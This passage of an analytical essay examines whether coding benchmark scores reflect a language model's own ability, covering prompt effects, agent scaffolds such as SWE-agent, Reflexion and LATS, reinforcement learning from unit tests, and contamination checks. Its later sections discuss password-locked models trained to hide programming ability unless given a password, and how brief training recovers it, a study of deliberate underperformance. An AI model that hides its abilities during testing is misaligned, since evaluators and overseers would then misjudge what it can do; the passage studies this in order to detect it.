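The likely reason is that Codex had learned to predict how files from GitHub continue, and a file that already contains bugs will probably contain more. With the same weights, Codex wrote better programs when the prompt was clean, so its score after a buggy prompt underestimated its ability. Scores on ordinary prompts underestimated the password-locked models in the same way.

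Because the gap grew with model size, a tester who used only buggy prompts would underestimate the largest models most, and so would also underestimate the improvement from scale. The result comes from base models, so the size of the effect in today's assistants is uncertain.

### The in-context learning explanation

When the prompt contained buggy code, Codex wrote more code of the same quality, which looks like in-context learning with an unwanted result. In-context learning is also the basis of the strongest argument that prompts, rather than new abilities, explain what large models can do.

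In the main experiment, which Berti and colleagues describe, Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. On 20 of them, the models did little better than guessing when the prompt contained no solved examples. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which depends on knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. They suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, works by making the model do something similar to in-context learning without examples in the prompt.

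Applied to programming, the argument would be that a model needs no separate ability to program, because it can understand the description from its knowledge of English, recall similar code from its training data, and follow the pattern of any examples in the prompt. This is plausible for many short exercises, because public code contains thousands of functions like them.

The GPT-4 base model solved about two thirds of HumanEval without any solved examples, which conflicts with the claim that such examples are essential. This does not refute the whole explanation, since the input-output pairs in the prompts may have helped and GPT-4 may have memorized some solutions. Berti and colleagues doubt that the explanation fits newer models, citing results such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 93.7% on code generation. Their objection is weaker, because an instruction-tuned model's high score doesn't show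 how the model achieved it.

In-context learning is itself an ability that models acquire in training. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama 2 model further on a new language, then tested it on simple puzzles, such as picking the largest number in a list. The prompts contained only examples, with no written instructions. Training on the new language alone destroyed almost all of the model's in-context learning within 2,000 steps. When the training text also included some English, the model kept more than 94% of that ability. The puzzles were the same in both cases, so the difference must have been in the weights.

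Researchers have also found internal mechanisms for some kinds of in-context learning. Suppose a prompt shows the pattern "cat, dog, cat" and the model must continue "sun, moon" in the same way. In the mechanism that Berti and colleagues describe, early parts of the network turn the words into abstract symbols, such as A and B. Later parts predict the next symbol, and the last parts turn it back into a word. The mechanism appeared in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four smaller GPT-2 models lacked a robust version of its first stage and did poorly on the task. In-context learning of this kind is therefore a better candidate for internal emergence than most of the abilities it is said to explain. If programming depended on it, we would still have to ask how the model learned to learn from a prompt.

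*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that we can't credit an ability to the prompt at all, because instructions and solved examples are both just patterns of activity inside the network, and the behaviour belongs to the model as a whole. But an experimenter can measure a prompt's effect by changing it while keeping the weights fixed, even though a prompt achieves nothing without a model that can use it. If the prompt contains the finished function and the model copies it, we learn very little about whether the model can program, regardless of what happened inside the network.

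A zero-shot test can settle part of this dispute. If a base model gets only a description and a signature, and writes working programs for problems unlike any in its training data, it can't have learned the solutions from examples in the prompt or remembered them. It may still be combining its knowledge of English and code, but that is a large part of what we mean by being able to program. The test should use a base model because success by an instruction-tuned one would be compatible with Lu and colleagues' idea of in-context learning without visible examples.

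Failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model may continue the description instead of writing code. To check whether format caused the failure, the tester can add a few unrelated solved problems to the prompt. If these help as much as closely related ones, format was probably the cause. If only the related ones help, the model is probably taking part of the solution from them.

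## Separating the model from the tools and feedback around it

A programming agent is a model plus a scaffold (also called a *harness*), and its score reflects both. A prompt gives the model only what someone wrote beforehand, while a scaffold also lets it gather information as it works. This is why error messages helped GPT-4 more than new wording did in Hou and Ji's experiment.

### One bug fix, step by step

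*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold of the same name for repairing real software. One example is a bug in a Python file that classifies equations. The code recognises one type of equation by its coefficients but doesn't check that all the powers are the same. The table builds on this example and fills in the other steps of a typical run.

| Step | What happens | What it adds |
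|---|---|---|
| Search | The model searches for a term, and the scaffold lists up to 50 matches | Information about the existing code |
| Read | The model opens the file, which has 3,093 lines, and sees up to 100 at a time | Information about the existing code |
| Reason | The model writes that the code must compare the powers | Only more computation |
| Edit | The model replaces four lines, and a checker rejects the edit if it finds certain errors, such as bad syntax | Information about slips in the new code |
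| Test | The model runs some tests and reads the error message | Information about what the new code does |
| Revise | The model writes down why the test failed and edits again | Only more computation, apart from a new syntax check |

The model writes each action as a text command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model submits its changes or reaches a spending limit, which Yang and colleagues set at $4 per issue.

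The existing code is part of the task, and a human programmer would need to read it too. Test results are different because they show whether the model's own work is right, though how much they show depends on who wrote the tests. A model that misreads "digits" as "numbers" in `generate_integers` will probably write a test that expects 10, 12 and 14, and its wrong function will pass, whereas a test from the problem's author would expose the mistake.

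### Reflexion and LATS

The two methods that Li and Murr cite as prompt engineering, Reflexion and LATS, are scaffolds in which the model writes its own tests.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a function and up to six tests for it. If the function failed a test, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what went wrong and tried again with the explanation and test results in its prompt. The loop stopped when the function passed GPT-4's own tests or the attempts ran out. HumanEval's real tests were used only after the loop ended, to grade the final function. Reflexion scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

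On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, the same loop lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to faulty tests written by the model. Programs that passed these tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

The Reflexion paper also tested the loop with parts removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and GPT-4 with the full loop solved 68%. With tests but no written explanations, the score stayed at 60%, and with explanations but no tests, it fell to 52%. This suggests that reflection helps only when it has test results to work from, though each eight-point difference is only four problems. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% with and without the loop.

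Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced the single chain of revisions with a tree. In each round, LATS picks a program from the tree, has the model write five new versions, and runs four tests that the model wrote. It then updates the values of the programs along that branch. To pick a program, it looks for the highest result of this formula:

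value + *w* × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this program)

The second term favours programs that the search has rarely visited. Suppose *w* is 1 and the parent has had eight visits. A program with a value of 0.75 and six visits scores 1.34, and one with a value of 0.50 and two visits scores 1.52, so LATS explores the second program next. The search stops on success or after eight rounds, by which time the model may have written 40 programs. LATS submits the program with the highest value.

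Li and Murr quote 94.4% for LATS with GPT-4, but the version of the LATS paper published in 2024 gives 92.7%. Zhou and colleagues list the same 80.1% baseline as Shinn and colleagues. Both papers report their results as pass@1 because the scaffold submits one program per problem, however many it writes. In Li and Murr's tests, both versions of GPT-4 beat the 80.1% baseline with a single plain request, so that baseline was already low by late 2023.

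### Plain retries on HumanEval

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran these scaffolds alongside much simpler methods. Their "retry" method repeats the same request up to five times until a program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature. The LDB scaffold debugs a program by following its execution step by step. Most scores are averages of five runs, and the cost is for all 164 problems with the April 2024 model.

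| Method | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, April 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 86.5% | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 80.2% | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 83.5% | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB | 91.2% | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Retry | 88.8% | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 90.6% | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Reflexion and LATS did worse than a plain request with both versions of GPT-4, and LATS cost about 70 times as much. LDB did better, but not significantly better than warming. Retrying gives the model no information about its mistakes. The two or three points gained by retrying come from using the example tests to choose among several programs, so they aren't evidence that the model can debug.

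Reflexion may have scored below the plain model because some correct programs failed the tests the model wrote, and further revision could break them. In Shinn and colleagues' HumanEval results, 40% of the programs that failed these tests were correct. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the LATS code marked some incorrect programs as correct.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that LATS used 80 times as much computation per problem on HumanEval. It argues that LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute, because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Kapoor and colleagues' rerun undermines this argument, because GPT-4 with a plain request beat GPT-3.5 with LATS by about nine points. They caution that planning and reflection may still help on harder tasks.

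### The same model in different scaffolds

The tools around a model have large effects on harder tasks. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real Python projects. The model solved 2.7% when a search program chose the relevant files and the model wrote a patch in one go. It solved 11.0% with a command line, which let it explore the code and run it, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's special commands. These commands mostly presented the same information more conveniently, yet they added almost as much to the score as the command line had.

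A badly designed tool can be worse than none. When SWE-agent showed search results one at a time, GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through all of them and scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

Changing the scaffold can also change which model scores higher. When each model wrote a patch in one go, Claude 3 Opus scored 4.3% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.7%. In SWE-agent, whose commands Yang and colleagues had developed with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.0%.

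Some scaffolds set most of the steps in advance. *Agentless* (2024) describes a fixed sequence in which the model locates the faulty code, writes repairs and checks them. Combining the model's guesses with a text-similarity search found the right file 81.7% of the time. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes the other extreme, mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a Bash command line and leaves everything else to the model.

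*ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. The best solved 147 issues and the others between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 of these were solved by all five. The paper attributes the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another solved to limits of the best scaffold's design. This doesn't follow, because five runs of one scaffold would also solve more issues in total than a single run.

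The same doubt applies to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which reports results on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If each scaffold's seven failures were spread randomly across the tasks, we would expect about 11 or 12 differences. Repeated runs of each scaffold would show whether the scaffolds suit different tasks or the failures are mostly luck.

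Random variation can also be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold on the total score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by four tasks out of 15, while the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

### How much is the model and how much the scaffold

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed entries from 2023 to 2025 on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Across nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues. The paper also fitted a formula that adds a model effect to a scaffold effect. The model effects spanned 47.9 points and the scaffold effects 37.6. The formula matched the scores very closely, which is unsurprising because it has 16 adjustable constants for 20 scores.

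Leaderboard entries come from different teams, who may have put more work into some scaffolds than others. Three entries with the same scaffold name and model, submitted on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the scaffolds caused the differences.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when the model ran in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold.

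Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a better-controlled comparison on a corrected version of that test. They put three open-weight models through the same 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Here are the spreads from all three sources, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | 15.6 (median) | 12.0 (median) |
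| SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 (Opus 4.5) | 4.9 (six models) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 | 6.1, 7.6 and 12.5 |

The scaffold mattered at least as much as the model in the first two comparisons and much less in the third. These spreads depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Six similar models will score similarly in any scaffold, and one poor scaffold is enough to produce a large gap.

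Researchers also disagree about whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. Liu and colleagues found that, of two scaffolds, the one that worked better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked worse with GPT-4o, so no fixed correction for the scaffold could recover a ranking of the models. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the rank order stayed stable even though scores became harder to predict.

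### Whether newer models need less help

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also gives the usual reason to expect scaffolds to matter less for newer models, which is that more capable models need less elicitation. At first sight, Dan and colleagues' results fit this expectation. In their experiment, mini-SWE-agent offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, added special tools for reading, searching and editing, and had no time limit.

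| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The extra tools made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Inkling, the weakest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but it did worse in Pi than with only a command line, so more tools did not reliably help it either. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo gained seven points from SWE-agent's special commands.

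However, the stronger models scored so high that their results had little room to vary between scaffolds. If we count failures instead, Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of the tasks in its worst scaffold and 2.3% in its best, a ratio of 1.7. Inkling failed 15.9% and 8.4%, a ratio of 1.9. By this measure, the two models were almost equally sensitive to the scaffold, and only GLM-5.3 was clearly less sensitive, with a ratio of 1.3. Each combination of model and scaffold also had only one counted attempt per task.

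Strong models' scores have differed widely between scaffolds on tests that left more room for a difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. A good command-line scaffold now seems to be enough for the best models on tasks like these, but a poor one can still lower a strong model's score. It is not yet clear whether elaborate scaffolds still help on tasks that current models mostly fail.

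The choice of scaffold did affect cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

### Whether tool use counts as the model's ability

Some researchers hold that a tool-using system's success isn't the model's own. A scaffold like Agentless contains human knowledge about how to repair software, and a Python interpreter runs code exactly, which the model can't do by itself. If one model can score 34% or 68% depending on the program around it, neither figure describes the model alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds and not crediting it with an advantage that appears in only one.

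The opposing view is that knowing when to run a test and how to interpret the result is part of being able to program. Programmers run their code all the time, and nobody judges them by whether their first draft is perfect. Yang and colleagues compare their special commands to the editors that human engineers use. A tool is also useless to a model that can't interpret its output, as StarChat-beta's results with Reflexion suggest.

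Dan and colleagues' records support the second view. How the agents spent their time depended more on the model than on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 spent 30% to 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, while Inkling spent 42% to 51% reading and searching. Runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, even after adjusting for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run. This may partly be because runs that are going well are more likely to reach a final test. Extra computation alone was not enough for success, since a typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as a successful one.

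Much of the dispute can be resolved by asking what each tool supplies. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule that a reasonable prompt must not itself supply the capability also works for tools. A command line runs good and bad programs alike and doesn't contain the solution, so using it well is reasonable evidence of programming ability. A scaffold that reveals the hidden tests supplies part of the answer. A fixed repair procedure falls in between because it handles the planning but leaves the model to write the code.

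Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two purposes for testing. Researchers want to know what made a model better, while companies choosing a product care about the whole system and its price. Li and Murr's claim was about what GPT-4 does without help, so results from agents can neither support nor refute it.

### What a bare command line can settle

The mini-SWE-agent scaffold has no special search tool, prescribed sequence of steps or separate reflection stage, so a model that succeeds in it must have done the planning itself. Kimi K3's score of 97.5% therefore shows that a current model can repair real software without an elaborate scaffold, provided that it didn't remember the fixes.

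A failure is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success, because a time limit or an unfamiliar command format can make a capable model fail. Thirteen runs in Dan and colleagues' experiment failed because Pi or OpenCode had set up a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which has nothing to do with programming skill. A tester should rerun failed tasks in a second scaffold before concluding that the model can't do them.

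To measure how much a model depends on feedback, a tester can run it with a full command line and then with one that can read and edit files but not execute code. The drop in score measures how much running programs helps. The tester can also give the model the same number of tokens to reason without tools, which shows how much of that gain could have come from extra computation alone.

A minimal scaffold can also be more familiar to some models than to others. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote their own, nano-agent, to be certain that none of the models they tested had trained in it. One of those models, DeepSWE-preview, had trained in a richer scaffold called R2E-Gym, so its score in R2E-Gym could partly reflect practice with that scaffold.

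## Whether further training adds ability or brings out what was there

GPT-4 needed no special prompt in Li and Murr's tests partly because OpenAI had already taught it in post-training to treat a description as a task and reply with a program. Developers now also train many models to reason at length before answering, which testers used to have to request in the prompt. An assistant's zero-shot score therefore can't show how much of its ability came from next-token prediction alone.

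Some of the gain from post-training has little to do with skill. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Nvidia researchers describe a small reasoning model that scored badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic. It had been marking its final answers with the wrong symbols. After further training it did well on these tasks, and the researchers concluded that the format had been easy to learn. Habits of reasoning can also be present before reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a base model already used words associated with reflection and checking, and that reinforcement learning made these words more common.

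### How a model learns from unit tests

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its own attempts. For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, usually 8 or 16.
2. A sandbox, which keeps the programs away from the rest of the system, runs each of them on all the tests. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test in time and 0 otherwise.
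3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each working program scores about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6.
4. The software changes the model's weights to make the tokens of the working programs more probable and those of the failed programs less probable. It then repeats the process with new problems.

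The model gets no example solutions, so it can learn only from the programs it writes itself. If all the programs in a group fail, they get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.01% the chance is 0.16%. The method therefore works mainly on problems the model can already solve sometimes, which is a good reason to suspect that it brings out existing ability more than it adds new ability.

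Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that two models got better at programming after a first stage of training on mathematics problems alone. Scores on LiveCodeBench rose from 37.6% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 53.1% to 58.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the models much about writing Python. The models probably became better at using what they already knew about code, though they may also have learned to reason better in general.

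### When the starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning at many values of *k*, the number of attempts per problem. One of the two code models was CodeR1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 programming problems. Yue and colleagues tested it on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP. They tested the other, the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder, only on LiveCodeBench.

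The pass@k curves for code followed the same pattern as those for mathematics. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as *k* grew. Yue and colleagues give exact figures for a 7-billion-parameter base model that they trained on competition mathematics, here tested on problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
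|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A starting model might solve a problem 2% of the time and the trained model 60% of the time. With one attempt, they are 58 points apart. With 256 attempts, the starting model has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once, so the gap almost disappears. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the two curves should meet at large *k*. If it adds solutions to problems that were out of reach, the trained model should stay ahead, but it did not in these experiments.

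The lists of solved problems are consistent with this reading. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model and CodeR1 solved the same 19. The starting model alone solved four more, and CodeR1 alone solved one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar check on 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. Before training, that model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts.

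Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, meaning one trained on solutions written by a stronger model. In mathematics, its curve stayed well above the base model's at every *k*, so the method can detect added ability when it comes from another model.

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from true base models, but both of their code models started from models that had already been through post-training. The code results therefore show the effect of one more stage of training, but not how much programming ability came from next-token prediction. This greatly limits their relevance to the claim about GPT-4.

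### Why solving fewer problems does not mean learning nothing

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that reinforcement learning can produce real gains even when a model's overall pass@256 falls. If the model's true success rate on a training problem is about one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. Further practice on the problem can't raise that figure, but it does concentrate the model's answers on a few methods, which can hurt its performance on other problems.

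Researchers tested this in mathematics. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the model could learn only to avoid its wrong answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

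The experiment weakens the argument that a falling curve means further training added no new ability. But it doesn't fully establish that training did add ability, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it a few times in a thousand.

### Prolonged training

Nvidia's ProRL project tested whether much longer training would help. *Scaling Up RL* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. Training of this kind often penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. The team periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so the model could keep changing. For code, the team rewarded the share of tests passed, so the model could learn before it was able to write a fully working program. Pass@1 rose by an average of 13.9% on coding tests and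 54.8% on logic puzzles, though correct formatting accounts for some of the gain on puzzles.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, checked how much of the gains remained at large *k*. They allowed 1,024 or 2,048 attempts on tests such as LiveCodeBench and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Across all the tests, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved 2,388.

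Some such changes would appear even if the researchers had tested one model twice, because a model that very rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of attempts and not in the other. But chance should produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could explain some of the gains.

ProRL's results varied a lot by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of questions with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the first ProRL model was still ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. These three are the best evidence from ProRL that long training can do more than make existing solutions more likely.

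The evidence on AceReason-Nemotron conflicts more directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues report consistent gains from pass@64 up to pass@1024, and say their models solved previously unsolvable problems. Wu and colleagues tested the same family and found 56 losses and 28 gains for the smaller model, and 23 losses and 8 gains for the larger. These totals cover many kinds of test, so they don't rule out gains on particular ones.

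### A programming language no model had seen

The strongest case that further training adds programming ability is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

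An instruction-trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards did not help, because no program ever passed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests passed. The model improved at first but soon stalled, still writing almost no fully correct programs. After they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

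The model originally failed 12,800 times in a row, so its average success rate was probably less than 0.03%. The rate may not have been zero, since a language model gives some probability to almost any program, but going from there to nearly 100% is much more than making an occasional success reliable.

A better argument for the sceptic is that the model may have combined skills it already had. Sun and colleagues found that practice on another family of pattern-matching puzzles could replace the partial rewards, whereas practice on equally hard number puzzles could not. The new ability evidently built on related ones. But people also learn to program by combining simpler skills, and we would normally call the result a new ability. The training also involved 742 puzzles and hundreds of steps of feedback, far more than it should take to reveal a skill the model already had.

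On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial rewards never led to a complete solution. In a separate experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems where the balls moved in a qualitatively different way, such as along a perfectly repeating path.

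### Training length, choice of task and the limit on attempts

Training length alone can't explain why these studies disagree. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 kept falling as training went on, and even after ProRL's long training, the model had lost more solvable questions than it had gained. But the Manufactoria model would have looked like a failure if Sun and colleagues had stopped after 400 steps. Long training seems necessary for some hard problems but doesn't guarantee wider ability. *BroRL* (2025) treats the number of attempts per problem during training as a second way to scale training. When Yue and colleagues raised that number from 8 to 32, results at large *k* improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

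The choice of task explains more, because gains at large *k* tend to appear on tasks that the starting model rarely solves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen base model and a Gemma assistant on 48,000 maths problems. Pass@1024 most often fell, especially in mathematics, where the models were already strong. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. BoxNet is also one of the three puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead.

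The effect of further training also depends on the training data. The Qwen model's pass@1024 on the CodeContests programming problems moved in opposite directions after training on maths alone and after training that also included 5,000 coding problems.

Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before training and another 16 after, and compared the methods used. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on coding tests. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one LiveCodeBench problem about finding patterns near each other, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it searches.

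A method's absence from 16 base-model answers is only limited evidence that further training added it, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. The base model had also used binary search on a different LiveCodeBench problem, so it already knew the technique, and training seems to have changed when the model used it.

Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that such a change can raise pass@1024 even if the model learns no new method. Suppose the base model chooses a workable method once in 10,000 attempts and always succeeds with it. Its pass@1024 is about 10%. If training makes the model choose that method 100 times as often, pass@1024 rises to nearly 100%. A rise at large *k* therefore doesn't prove that training created a method. The model may also have learned something even if its score at large *k* falls.

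The limit on *k*, the number of attempts per problem, explains the rest of the disagreement. As with small tests, zero successes only put an upper bound on the true success rate. That bound is about 2% after 128 attempts at one problem and about 0.02% after 16,384.

On familiar kinds of programming problem, the evidence mostly suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce. The Manufactoria result shows that reinforcement learning can also add an ability, at least within a narrow family of puzzles and with partial rewards to get training started. None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026, so it remains unknown how much of such a model's programming ability came from post-training.

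### A few demonstrations as a test of hidden ability

A tester who suspects that a model has an ability it doesn't show can train it briefly on a few correct solutions and then test it on different problems. If its score rises sharply, the model probably already had the skill, because a few solutions can show it what kind of answer to give but can't contain the methods needed for hundreds of unrelated problems.

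This test is hard to validate on ordinary models because nobody knows in advance what they can do. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore used their password-locked models, whose hidden ability they could measure by supplying the password. For code, they used several thousand short problems that GPT-4 could solve. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four.

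They also locked one model's abilities in both programming and mathematics. Demonstrations in one subject usually restored performance in both. This is especially good evidence of elicitation, because seeing solved maths problems is very unlikely to have taught the model to program.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the locked model outperformed that model but often fell far short of its own full ability, however many solutions it was given. A tester who can supply only mediocre solutions may therefore underestimate a strong model's programming ability.

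Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and no demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but was less reliable overall. Its success depended on the quality of the locked model's initial answers. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a very poor one, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reward, and much of its ability stayed hidden. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the researchers had locked a model into producing random tokens.

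Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones in this study. The researchers had specifically trained the strong behaviour into their models before hiding it, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had been locked from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

For programming, the test would be most informative on a base model, since an assistant has already seen thousands of demonstrations. The tester would also give the same few solutions to a model of similar size that has seen hardly any code. If only the model trained on code improves, its ability must have come from pre-training. If both improve, the demonstrations taught something or the problems were too easy. If neither improves, the ability may be absent, or the demonstrations may have been too poor or too few to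 bring it out.

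## Ruling out remembered solutions and weak tests

None of the controls so far would reveal that a model's training data contained the answers. A model can reproduce a remembered solution without help from the prompt, tools or a second attempt, and this can raise a base model's score as easily as an assistant's. Scores can also be too high because unit tests sometimes pass programs that don't work.

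### How a solution gets into the training data

HumanEval's solutions are on GitHub, so a model may have trained on an exact copy of the one for `generate_integers`. It may instead have trained on a paraphrase, such as the same function in Java or with different variable names, or on a similar function written independently of HumanEval, such as one that returns the odd digits between two numbers.

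Developers often look for contamination by searching the training data for text from the test. This finds exact copies, and near copies if the search tolerates small differences, but *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that simple rephrasing can defeat it. A close relative of a test problem may share hardly any text with it. It is also debatable whether a close relative counts as contamination, since models learn to program from programs like it.

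Some leaks help a model without containing the solution. The tests for one task in SWE-bench Verified require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 recalling in its reasoning that the web framework Django added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, so a search for the fix's code could easily miss the leak.

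### Matching text

Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, but *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect way to tell whether the model saw the official fix for a bug-fixing task. The method first tests whether the model can complete snippets of a project's code that are common in that project, rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If the model succeeds often enough, it has probably trained on the project. The method then checks whether the fix was in the project's public code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. On three open models with public training data, the method distinguished seen from unseen fixes with an AUC of about 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

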